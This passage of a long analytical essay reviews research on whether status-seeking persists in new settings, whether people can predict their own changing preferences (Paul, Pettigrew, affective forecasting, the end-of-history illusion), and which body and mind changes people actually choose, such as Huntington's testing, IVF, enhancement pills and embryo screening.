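The evidence that the motive is universal is weaker, and Anderson and colleagues call the cross-cultural research scant. The largest study they cite covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that those who felt respected were happier. But it asked whether people felt treated with respect and felt proud of something. Everyone in a village could say yes to both, so the answers don't measure status relative to others. A separate paper, *Striving for superiority*, describes an experiment on 226 people who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. So people everywhere probably want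 respect, but there is less evidence that they all want more of it than their neighbours have.

### What earns respect in fourteen countries

If people want respect, predicting their behaviour requires knowing what earns it. In *Human Status Criteria* (2020), Buss, Durkee and colleagues asked 2,751 people in 14 countries, including Brazil, China, Eritrea, Poland and Zimbabwe, how much each of up to 240 acts, traits and events would raise or lower a person's standing among their peers. The scale ran from −4 to +4, and most participants rated every item twice, once for a man and once for a woman.

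Being a trusted member of the group had the highest average rating, at 3.05, followed by intelligence at 2.96 and admission to a prestigious university at 2.95. Being known as a thief had the lowest, at −3.30, just below being dirty and being stupid. Raters in different countries seem to have largely agreed. When the researchers later asked small groups of Americans to rate the same items, their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.85 with those from each country, and the lowest correlation was 0.73.

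Participants also rated bravery, athletic ability and leadership as raising men's status somewhat more than women's, and attractiveness, domestic skills and chastity as raising women's status more than men's. The largest differences were for "acting masculine" and "acting feminine", which each raised one sex's status and lowered the other's. Buss and colleagues had expected wealth and career success to matter more for men, because they thought that ancestral women chose mates who could provide. The ratings did not support this, although hunting ability did matter more for men.

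The study probably overstates how much cultures agree about what earns status. American students suggested most of the original items, and although foreign researchers added others, the results could not include local sources of prestige that nobody thought of. The participants were easy to recruit and mostly in their early twenties, so the study reveals little about whom older Zimbabweans, for example, respect. Buss and colleagues left differences between countries for later research to explain.

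One culture might admire hunters, another doctors and another people who start companies. All three can be described as admiring skill at getting things that others value. This broad description is more likely to hold in a new society than a narrow one, but forecasters can predict much less from it. Someone who knew in 1950 that people admire valuable skills could not have worked out from this that teenagers would one day admire professional video-game players.

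### From small bands to internet forums

Eli Tyre argued in the LessWrong essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that status-seeking survives change. Like Sotala, he questioned the common claim that contraception proves evolution failed to shape human goals, and he offered status as a counterexample. People recognise status whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success, and some spend decades pursuing it in careers that early humans could not have imagined.

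Many readers objected, and Tyre later agreed that he had written the essay badly. In his restatement he accepts that evolution didn't give people the goal of spreading their genes. He rejects only the explanation that evolution can't make anyone want something abstract and has to rely on simple cues such as a sweet taste. A reader could get this explanation from Yudkowsky's account of many separate drives.

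Tyre compares status with sexual attraction. Learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make certain physical features less attractive to many heterosexual men, so those features seem to work as direct cues. He can't list similar cues for status, because its signs vary so much and keep changing. People even seek prestige on forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they can't just be responding to admiring looks. Tyre concludes that evolution can give people an abstract goal, which they then use their full intelligence to pursue.

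This is a good argument against the idea that all inborn motives depend on a fixed list of sights and tastes, but it is less convincing as a contrast between status and sex. Both motives carried over to new settings, since someone who uses a condom still satisfies a sexual desire, just as someone who wins an argument on a forum still satisfies a desire for standing. If contraception counts as a failure because sex no longer leads to children, then status-seeking should also be judged by whether it still leads to children.

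New human settings are also not independent tests of status-seeking. One reader of the essay pointed out that people build schools, armies and companies around titles, ceremonies and promotions because these motivate people. Similarly, forum designers can add a score beside each user's name because they know users will want a high one. Status-seeking may therefore seem unusually robust partly because people keep building settings that reward it.

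### A drive to feel liked or admired

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safer, doubts that evolution gave people status as a goal. In *Social status part 2/2*, he proposes an inborn drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, both stronger in some people than in others. He thinks much of what we call status-seeking comes from people learning which situations satisfy these drives.

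He illustrates the difference between drives and learning with everyday dangers. People avoid playing with loaded guns because they have learned what guns do, while many avoid large harmless spiders because of an inborn fear. Drives and learning both help keep people away from cliffs, and both may contribute to status-seeking.

In a discussion with Tyre, Byrnes imagined a boy called Bob who at lunch wants to sit with the popular children and at dinner dreams of being a film star. Bob may never have connected the two desires, though both look like status-seeking to an observer, and he doesn't need a concept of status to have either. Each imagined future might appeal to him simply because other people like him in it. Tyre replied that he had meant an intuitive concept that people need not put into words, and that the variety of ways people seek prestige is evidence that they have one.

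According to Byrnes, the drive to seek status on internet forums first develops through meeting people in person. A child feels good when someone she likes is pleased with her, and later she gets the same feeling in similar situations, such as reading a friendly comment. He thinks this can happen with certain social feelings but not with just any abstract goal, and certainly not with a desire to spread one's genes.

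Tyre and Byrnes make the same prediction about most settings, since people with high status usually feel admired. They differ on what would happen if admiration came without status. Byrnes mentions the possibility that everyone becomes addicted to flattering digital friends. Praise from a machine might satisfy someone with a drive to feel admired, even if no human being thought more of her, but someone who wanted status itself would find it worthless once she understood its source.

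Researchers could test this by giving some people a flattering companion for a year and seeing whether they put less effort into impressing colleagues and friends than people without one. They would need to assign the companions at random, because people who choose them may already care less about human company, or may be lonelier. A positive result wouldn't prove Byrnes right, since the companion could just take up time that participants would have spent on other people.

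### Is it true by definition?

Tyre himself raised another objection in a footnote to his original essay. Status-seeking may only seem to have carried over because we use the word "status" for whatever parts of the old motive survived.

One commenter argued that people seek the particular things their genes and learning lead them to seek, not status in general, and that "status" is our name for those things. Grooming is a sign of status in some other primate species, but learning this had not made him want more grooming. If people had evolved to want something slightly different, we would have called that status instead. Genetic fitness, by contrast, has a precise definition that doesn't depend on what people want, so it is easy to see when they fail to pursue it.

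Another reader asked how the idea would help predict whether a man will spend the evening with friends or work on a project, since seeing his friends improves his standing with them and working improves his chances of promotion. A third replied that the idea still rules out a lot, because most things the man could do that evening would leave his status unchanged or lower it. This reply is fair, but it works only if the forecaster can tell in advance which actions raise status.

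Other critics pointed to people who put huge effort into raising the level of a video-game character, or who follow Taylor Swift or LeBron James closely, with little benefit outside the game or the fandom. A defender answered that these are real forms of human status, even if outsiders don't value them. That is sometimes true, since a player whose friends can see her level may well gain their respect, and a fan who knows every song may gain standing among other fans. But if any activity that people care about counts as status-seeking, no behaviour could show that the motive had disappeared.

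The definition in Anderson and colleagues' review avoids this problem because, before observing anyone's behavior, researchers can ask group members whom they respect. By this measure, someone who plays alone and never tells anyone is not seeking status, whatever level she reaches. Nor is a fan who adores a singer but receives no admiration herself. Zeng and colleagues' account of prestige can explain why people admire skilled strangers, but that doesn't make the fan's devotion a pursuit of status. Under this definition, people still seek status in many new settings, but status-seeking no longer explains everything they do there.

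### Does rank still lead to children?

In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 46 studies of men in 33 non-industrial societies. They compared men's status, measured by things such as hunting ability, wealth and political influence, with their reproductive success, measured by things such as the number of surviving children. Men with higher status had greater reproductive success, but the correlation was only 0.19, which means that status accounted for about 4% of the variation between men. The correlation for other primates was 0.80. The researchers found no significant difference between foragers and farmers, although many forager societies are much more equal than farming ones.

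Thirty years earlier, Daniel Vining had argued that the relationship is reversed in modern industrial societies, where more socially successful people tend to have fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of how evolution shaped social behaviour. If people seek status because it once helped them to reproduce, it seemed odd that those who gained it had fewer children.

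Later research showed that the link between status and number of children depends on whose status is measured and how. In 2006 Rosemary Hopcroft reported that American men with higher incomes had more biological children than other men, while women with higher incomes had fewer than other women. In 2008 Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found that British men born in 1958 also tended to have more children if they had higher incomes, mainly because men with low incomes were more likely to be childless. Education is often related to family size differently than income is, so a study that combines the two can hide both relationships.

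The pattern for women can also change within a few decades. Martin Kolk found that among Swedes born between 1940 and 1970, men with higher lifetime incomes had more children throughout the period. Women with higher incomes had fewer children in the oldest groups, but this relationship gradually reversed among women born later. Vining's claim is therefore too general, at least for men and probably for some recent groups of women.

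These results don't show that seeking status leads to more children. Women may prefer to have children with men who earn more, but fathers may also work harder because they have families to support. Income is also an imperfect measure of respect, since a badly paid priest can be more respected than a rich landlord.

People don't adjust their pursuit of status to its effect on reproduction. Women could want the respect that came with a career without knowing whether it would mean more or fewer children. The motive's biological function would therefore have been a poor guide for forecasting how long people would keep pursuing status as births fell.

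### What a forecaster can expect

People will probably compete for status in most new settings, as long as their desires are similar to those of people today. Greater wealth is unlikely to end the competition, because no amount of production can give everyone above-average standing in the same group. In a survey from the 1990s, about half of the participants said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, even though prices would be the same.

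People can make competition for status less harsh by forming more groups. If a club of a hundred people splits into twenty clubs of five, there are twenty top places instead of one. The internet makes such clubs easy to form, and in experiments people often prefer a high rank in a small group to a low rank in a large one. But it is hard to predict which clubs people will form or whose opinion they will care about. An office worker who once compared herself with her neighbours may now compare herself more with strangers who share her hobby.

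It is just as hard to predict what people will do to win respect. One study that Anderson and colleagues cite found that people in the United States tried to gain status by showing competence, while Latin Americans emphasized generosity more. In another, male students from the American South reacted more angrily than northerners when a researcher's assistant bumped into them and insulted them. The same motive can lead one person to pay for a hospital and another to start a fight, and European gentlemen once risked their lives in duels over insults that their descendants would ignore.

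Anderson and colleagues say that people gaining and losing status with cool indifference would count heavily against their view. A convincing case would be a large community of people with unaltered desires, free to compete and secure in their friendships and income, who did not mind losing the respect of those around them and would give up nothing to win it back. A few indifferent individuals wouldn't be enough, because even a universal motive can vary in strength, and some people may hide their disappointment. Nor would a society that had deliberately removed the desire for status, since that would show only that people can change it.

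## Can people predict what they themselves will want?

Someone deciding whether to change her life has evidence that no outside forecaster has. She can remember how earlier choices felt and try to imagine the new one. This won't help if she imagines it wrongly, or if she imagines it correctly but comes to want something else.

Suppose a man who loves silence moves to a remote cottage. If the silence makes him miserable, he was wrong about how it would feel. If he enjoys it as much as he expected but after a few years cares more about having neighbours, he was right about the feeling, but what he wants has changed. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) draws a related distinction between preferences that change because someone learns something about the world and preferences that change without such learning.

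### An offer to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that neither kind of forecast works for some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The vampires in her example are immortal, fast and strong, and they drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they say it is wonderful. In her version for the Oxford University Press blog, they add that they can't really explain it to a mere human.

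Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally by what each option would be like, you need at least a rough idea of how good or bad it would be for you.
2. You can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, so you can't value them in advance.
3. Some of these experiences also change what you value.
4. Your present preferences and your later ones may then rank the options differently, and neither ranking is a neutral basis for the choice.

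For step 2, Paul borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but when she first sees red, she learns what seeing it is like. Until then, Paul says, she can't tell whether red will delight or terrify her. Paul calls such experiences *epistemically transformative*. A *personally transformative* experience changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while becoming a vampire would presumably be both.

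Step 4 would be a problem even if step 2 were false. Even if you knew exactly how much you would enjoy drinking blood as a vampire, you might still find the idea of enjoying it horrible, while your vampire self would be glad you had accepted the change. Going by your present ranking ignores the person who will live with the result, but going by the later one means deferring to someone who will exist only if you accept.

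Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described choices like this earlier, in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A big decision, as she defines it, changes the person who makes it and can't be undone. The person makes it knowingly, and the rejected option continues to haunt them. In one of her examples, a man hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had after becoming parents. He eventually had a child and became boring, but he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks who could say whether he chose correctly, since the man who feared becoming boring and the happy father would judge by different preferences.

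### Choosing whether to have a child

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) applies the argument to parenthood. Guides for prospective parents tell people to imagine life with a child and ask whether it would make them happier. Paul thinks nobody can do this reliably before having a first child, because caring for other people's children is too different. A prospective parent can't know how strongly she will feel about the child, or how those feelings will affect her career, friendships or marriage. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to choose either to have a child or to remain childless based on what parenthood would be like.

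Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules still require values for the outcomes. A diner who knows what bad seafood tastes like can order steak to avoid the risk. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but doesn't know how delicious or disgusting it might be.

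Paul's conclusion doesn't cover a farmer who has children because he needs help with the harvest, since he isn't choosing by what parenthood feels like. In her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover the new life and the person you would become. If people do choose this way, a forecaster would need to know how much they value discovery for its own sake, and may not be able to learn this from their past meals or family sizes.

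Step 2 seems too strong as Paul applies it to parents. She says that a prospective parent can't determine the value of having a child with any accuracy. But most adults know what it is like to lose sleep, worry about someone they love and have less money, so they aren't as ignorant about parenthood as Mary is about red. They may still be unable to imagine how they will love their own child, and that could outweigh everything else, as Paul points out.

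### Generalising from grapes

The cognitive scientists Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman built a computer model of how people can sensibly value things they have never tried. In their example, a man at a market sees a small yellow fruit next to red, blue and green grapes. He has never eaten a yellow one, but he eats it because it looks like a grape and he likes grapes.

The model sorts foods into a tree, in which grapes are a kind of fruit and green grapes are a kind of grape. It assumes that foods with the same shape tend to taste alike, while foods with the same colour may not. Zimmerman and Ullman gave it experience of green grapes and green broccoli, then presented a yellow object shaped like a grape. The model placed the object near the green grapes and predicted a similar taste and amount of pleasure.

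An invented calculation shows how this provides the value that Paul says is missing. Suppose the man is 90% sure that the object is a grape. He expects 8 points of pleasure from a grape and 2 from an unfamiliar fruit. Then eating it is worth

$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2 = 7.4$$

points to him, though he has never tasted it.

This resembles McFadden's method for the new railway and has a similar weakness. The further up the tree a new thing branches off, the less people can infer about it from the old things. Durian, a pungent fruit that people struggle to compare to anything, is harder to value than a yellow grape. Zimmerman and Ullman suggest that someone might try durian because she likes novelty, which she can know about herself without knowing how durian tastes. They admit that their model would have little information to use if someone wanted to trade one of her senses for a new one.

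The model is a good answer to the claim that people can never value a new experience rationally, and it explains why some new experiences are harder to value than others. But it doesn't answer step 4, because the man at the market will like the same things after eating the grape, so he never has to choose between two sets of preferences.

### Asking those who have already changed

A prospective vampire who can't imagine the life could ask vampires about it. As Paul replies, their descriptions won't convey what being a vampire is like, but she may not need to know that to predict whether she would like it. If nine in ten people who share her tastes love durian, she has good reason to expect to like it, even though she can't imagine the flavour.

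Paul considers using this approach to decide whether to have a child, by comparing how many people end up better off with children and how many without. She read the research available in 2015 as mixed, with many measures showing lower life satisfaction among parents who had children at home. She finds it bizarre to choose this way. In her example, Sally has always expected a child to make her happy, but would remain childless because of an average, as if her own feelings didn't matter.

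Researchers could take feelings like Sally's into account, though, by comparing parents who had always wanted children with parents who hadn't. Sally could then look at the results for the people most like her. Paul answers that research on well-being can't yet make such tailored predictions, and she doubts that more research would fully solve the problem. It still seems reasonable to use the statistics with caution.

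A more serious difficulty is that a change may itself cause people to approve of it afterwards. The philosopher Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She prefers to wait, but if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited. Her later gladness would be sincere, but it hardly shows that she should conceive now. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with government nudges, which people may approve of afterwards only because the nudges changed their values.

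People can also regret whichever option they choose. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had.

The most useful evidence comes from people who have changed and then changed back, though it is unavailable for irreversible changes. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose surgeons had reversed theirs. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did, although both groups had experienced it. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have lowered their expectations. People who stop taking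 appetite drugs can similarly compare being more and less hungry.

### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew answers step 4 by counting the preferences of several selves. In his short essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he compares a person to a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of all of them.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. At present she would score police work at 3 and conservation at 5. But people often take on values that suit their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to value conformity more and score police work at 10. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of $\alpha$ and gives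 her future self the rest. Conservation is then worth 5, and police work is worth

$$3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha) = 10 - 7\alpha.$$

She should join the police if $\alpha$, the weight on her present self, is below 5/7 (about 0.71). Police work scores 5.8 when $\alpha$ is 0.6, which is higher than the alternative, but 4.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.8, which is lower.

People's past preferences can also matter to their decisions. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study, but then stopped caring about music and wanted to study physics. Her earlier self's hard work at school helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what that self wanted. He compares her to a granddaughter who considers her late grandmother's wishes because the grandmother made sacrifices for her.

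The calculation works only if all the selves use the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones. If Aneri's 10 as a police officer expressed only as much enthusiasm as a 5 does now, police work would be worth $5 - 2\alpha$, and conservation would win whenever the present self had any weight. The method also assumes that each self has definite preferences. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) question whether people facing such decisions have them or construct them on the spot.

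The main objection to Pettigrew's theory is that the weights given to a person's different selves are arbitrary. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) notes that the theory requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of our memories and values. He uses this to defend Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, although he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later, morally better values, and that Pettigrew's theory would also allow this.

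Pettigrew accepts that his approach leaves "a lot of wiggle room". It shows which disagreements about weights matter, since anyone who assigns Aneri's present self a weight below 0.71 will give her the same advice. But it doesn't provide the neutral basis that Paul said was missing.

A forecaster needs the weights people actually use, whether or not they are correct, and Zimmerman and Ullman tried to measure these. They asked people recruited online to imagine choosing between petting a puppy for five minutes and receiving mildly painful electric shocks for five minutes. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated the puppy at about 70 and the shocks at about −65. They were also asked to imagine that, before choosing, they could press a button that would change their preferences for five minutes. When the button made the puppy even more pleasant, 71% said they would press it. When it made the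 shocks 20 points more pleasant than the puppy, only 48% (31 of 64) said they would.

Anyone who counted only her future feelings would press the second button, because she would enjoy the shocks at 90 instead of the puppy at 70. If she gives weight $\alpha$ to what she thinks of shocks now, pressing it is worth

$$90(1-\alpha) - 65\alpha = 90 - 155\alpha,$$

which equals 70 when $\alpha$ is about 0.13. Zimmerman and Ullman estimated a weight of about 0.1. But half of the participants might have ignored their present preferences while the other half followed nothing else. Some people also refused even the first button, and one compared it to taking a drug. The results show that people don't simply choose whichever self would be happiest, but a five-minute change in an imaginary experiment is weak evidence about the weights they would use for a permanent one.

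### Forecasting feelings

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings and for how long. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked university teachers how they would feel in the years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. The teachers expected the decision to make a large difference. But among people who had been through it in the previous five years, those who got tenure were not significantly happier than those who didn't.

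Gilbert and Wilson suggest that people imagine a future event and forget the other things that will occupy them, such as friends, hobbies and ordinary work. People also underestimate how good they are at making sense of bad news. For example, someone denied tenure may decide within a year that she never liked the department.

In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent error comes from how researchers ask the questions. A student who is asked "How will you feel if you get a bad grade?" predicts how he will feel about the grade. After the exam, researchers ask how he feels in general, and by then he may be thinking about something else. They had people predict and later report their feelings about an election result or an exam grade. People predicted the strength of their feelings accurately when both questions were about the event, and overestimated it only when the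 later question was about how they felt in general.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine's group had left out many relevant studies and misclassified others. In their own analysis, people still overestimated their feelings in studies without the flaw Levine's group had identified. The dispute is about how large the error is, and Levine's criticism probably explains part of it. But someone deciding whether to take a job wants to know how she will feel on ordinary days, not just when she thinks about the job. If she answers the wrong question, as many of Levine's participants did, she can predict her feelings about the job correctly and still make a bad decision.

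In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues studied a much more serious change. They gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 similar healthy people, who used them to report their mood several times a day for a week. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but the healthy people expected their own mood to be much worse if they were on dialysis. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the sickest patients may not have taken part. The healthy people may also have pictured the treatment itself and not a whole week, as Levine would suspect.

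The study shows that people can be badly wrong about how a condition will feel. It does not show that patients come to want dialysis, and many still hope for a transplant. Their moods may have recovered while their preference for healthy kidneys stayed the same, so it would usually be wrong to infer from their good moods that they would turn down a transplant.

### Do people know how much they will change?

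The best-known research on this question suggests that people underestimate how much what they want will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. As 80,000 Hours' *We change more than we expect* explains, half of them described how they had been ten years earlier, and the other half predicted how they would be in ten years. This let the researchers compare, for instance, how much 20-year-olds expected to change by 30 with how much 30-year-olds thought they had changed since 20. At every age, people reported more change in the past than they expected in the future.

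In one experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. The first group seems to have been willing to pay more because they wrongly expected their taste to last.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their earlier selves instead of measuring actual change. People who exaggerate how much they have changed would produce the same results even if they predicted the future perfectly. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer for personality, because they had compared their results with an American survey that tested the same people about ten years apart. The change it measured was closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted.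 The researchers had no similar check for values.

A cautious forecaster could also produce this pattern. Suppose a woman is equally likely to become one point more adventurous or one point less. Her best single guess is that she will stay the same, because her expected change is zero. Either way, she will change by one point. When she later reports that change, it will look as if she had wrongly expected none.

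Following the same people through time avoids relying on memory. Harris and Busseri used a survey that had interviewed American adults three times, about nine years apart. At the second interview, people rated their current satisfaction with life and predicted what it would be in ten years. The researchers compared these predictions with people's actual ratings at the third interview. Busseri and Harris (2020) summarize the results in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, where they say that most people were accurate or expected too much change.

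Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that the analysis had focused on average trends, which can hide changes in individuals. If one person's rating rises from 7 to 9 and another's falls from 7 to 5, the average stays the same. This is a fair point, but measuring individual changes can overstate change. Someone whose satisfaction is steady may still answer 7 in one interview and 8 in another, and the difference would count as a change she failed to predict. Busseri and Harris stood by their conclusion.

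Other researchers have found the original pattern again. In 2022 Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura reported that the pattern was weaker in Japan than in the United States, which suggests it depends partly on how a culture encourages people to think about themselves. But repeating the comparison between memories and predictions can't show which of the two is wrong.

Life satisfaction is also a poor measure of values. A new parent might rate her life at 7 both before and after the birth even though her priorities have changed, and someone who loses his job might drop from 8 to 4 but still want the same things. To find out whether people foresee changes in their values, researchers would have to ask them to predict their future values and say how sure they are, then ask the same people about their values ten years later.

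## Which changes to body and mind do people choose when they can?

Before a technology exists, researchers can only ask people whether they would use it. Once it exists, researchers can compare those answers with what people do. One of the best comparisons involves a medical test. The test doesn't alter the body, but its result is as permanent as many alterations because people can't unlearn it.

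### A test that most people said they wanted

Huntington's disease slowly destroys a person's control of movement and ability to think, usually from middle age. Anyone with an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. In 1983 researchers found roughly where the gene lies, so healthy people might soon be able to learn whether they would become ill. Maat-Kievit, Vegter-van der Vlis and colleagues report in *Paradox of a better test for Huntington's disease* that 57% to 84% of people at risk expressed interest in the test before it was available. Only 2% to 16% took it in the earlier studies they cite, and they found that 24% did in the Netherlands.

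The first predictive test for Huntington's disease was awkward because it needed blood from several relatives. Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias Complex*, thought that demand might well increase once a direct test existed. The direct test came in 1993, and Dutch applications rose for a while and then fell. The old test had left some doubt about the result, but only 16 of the 224 people who had taken it asked for the new one.

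Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of Predictive Testing*, estimate that 17.4% of British people with a 50% risk of Huntington's disease took the predictive test between 1994 and 2014. They think many earlier estimates were too high because those estimates left out people who joined the at-risk group over time. For example, if 100 people are at risk at the start, 50 more join later, and 30 take the test, the uptake is 20%. Dividing by the original 100 would give 30%.

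The stated preferences still partly predicted what people did. According to *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, many people who had said they would take the test didn't, but nobody who had said they wouldn't take it did. Suppose, roughly, that 70 people in 100 say yes and 17 of those 70 take the test. About a quarter of the people who said yes would then have predicted their own choice correctly, compared with everyone who said no.

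Saying yes to a hypothetical test has no consequences and doesn't commit anyone to a date. Someone could sincerely want to know her future and still put off finding out every year for twenty years. *Decreasing uptake of predictive testing for Huntington's disease in a German centre* (Bernhardt, Schwan and colleagues, 2008) found a gap between wanting the test and asking for the result, even among people who had already come for genetic counselling. At the outset 71% wanted the test, but the share who went on to ask for their result fell from 67% to 38% over the study's twelve years.

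The main reason people gave for refusing the test was fear that they couldn't cope with a bad result. They may have been wrong about this, as people often are about their future feelings. Maat-Kievit and colleagues cite reports that people who learned they carried the gene felt less distress afterwards, while many who learned they didn't carry it felt no relief. But these people had chosen to take the test, and were probably the ones best able to cope with the result.

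### The first test-tube baby

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Doctors had fertilised her mother's egg in a laboratory and put the embryo in her mother's womb. Some writers use the later history of IVF as evidence that people get used to reproductive technology. For example, The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* uses IVF to argue that fears of such technology can fade.

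In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". About ten days after Brown's birth, Gallup found 60% in favour of the procedure and just over a quarter opposed. Kiefer (2003) reports in *Gallup Brain* that 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and couldn't have one otherwise.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes the rapid conversion this seems to show, pointing out that the public first reacted to the birth with fascination and approval. The polls don't show how much people changed their minds, because they asked different questions. Gallup described a husband and wife who could not have a child by any other means, which is a more sympathetic case than test-tube babies in general. Polls that tracked the same issue over time found a smaller change. *Community attitudes to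 assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints another poll from August 1978, a Harris survey of 1,501 American women. 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, but only 21% would have offered it to unmarried couples and 11% to lesbians or homosexuals. Asked whether they would like to pick their baby's characteristics before birth, 69% said no and 27% said yes. So most of the women accepted a new way of getting something familiar, a married couple's own child, but far fewer supported the other uses they were asked about.

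In the Gallup poll, 75% of people who could explain IVF approved of it, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. People who had been to college were much better at explaining IVF than those who had left school after grade school, and they were also more likely to approve of it (74% compared with 30%). The higher approval among people who could explain IVF could therefore come from age, income or religion as easily as from understanding.

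IVF also doesn't outweigh the lesson of the Huntington's test. The polls tracked approval of other people's use of IVF, and the 53% who said they would have used it themselves were imagining an infertility that most of them never faced. To check their forecast, someone would have to follow those who turned out to be infertile and count how many tried IVF, allowing for those who couldn't afford it.

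### Pills for concentration and pills for kindness

People may refuse a change because it is dangerous, expensive or unfair. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) looked for another reason. They ran four studies asking healthy young people about drugs that would improve their social, emotional or cognitive traits.

Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) describes a study in which people rated how fundamental various traits are to who someone is. They rated reflexes lowest, followed by rote memory and wakefulness. Concentration and musical ability were in the middle, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness were at the top. People were much more reluctant to take a pill to improve a trait they considered fundamental. They would rather concentrate better than become kinder, and the concern they mentioned most was authenticity.

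The preference for changing minor traits depended on how the pill was described. When an advertising slogan written by the researchers presented the same pill as enabling a person's true self instead of enhancing it, interest in changing a fundamental trait rose and that preference disappeared. If people were protecting who they are, they had no settled view about whether the pill threatened it, and a slogan could give them one.

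People's moral views didn't help much either. How acceptable someone found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. So at least for these pills, polls about what society should allow are the wrong evidence for predicting use.

The line between treatment and enhancement also depends on how a change is described. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* points out that a vaccine could count as preventing a disease or as enhancing the immune system, and that slowing ageing raises the same difficulty. If people accept treatments more readily than enhancements, their response to a new product will depend a lot on which it is called.

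### Embryos and brain implants

Couples using IVF often have several embryos and must choose one to implant. Polygenic screening adds up the small effects of many genes to estimate each embryo's chance of, say, developing heart disease or doing well at school. Parents can only use it to choose among the embryos they have, because screening doesn't change an embryo's genes.

*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, describes an American survey from January 2022. Some participants imagined that they were already using IVF and were offered free, safe embryo screening that would raise their child's chance of entering a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Others considered editing an embryo's genes or taking a free course for the college entrance exam, with the same benefit. More than four in ten said they would use the screening, according to Prospect's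 *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence* (2023). Gene editing was less popular than screening, and the course was more popular. The researchers also told some people that nine in ten parents used the service and others that one in ten did, and those who heard the higher number were somewhat more willing to use it.

Four in ten is a large share for such a small benefit, but the survey question left out most of the reasons to refuse. Real screening costs money, and anyone who isn't infertile must first choose to go through IVF. The Huntington's surveys also suggest that the share who say yes is an upper limit on the share who would actually use screening.

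Other surveys find that support depends heavily on the purpose. STAT and Harvard (2016) found that 26% of Americans thought it should be legal to change unborn babies' genes to prevent serious disease, and 11% to improve intelligence or appearance. For embryo screening, which is milder, Harvard Medical School reports a 2023 survey in which 77% approved of selecting against certain physical illnesses. *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* (Dutchen, 2024) reports that about a third approved of selecting for traits unrelated to disease. That is close to the 27% of women in 1978 who wanted to pick their baby's characteristics. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but after forty-five years of IVF, most people still don't seem to favor choosing traits.

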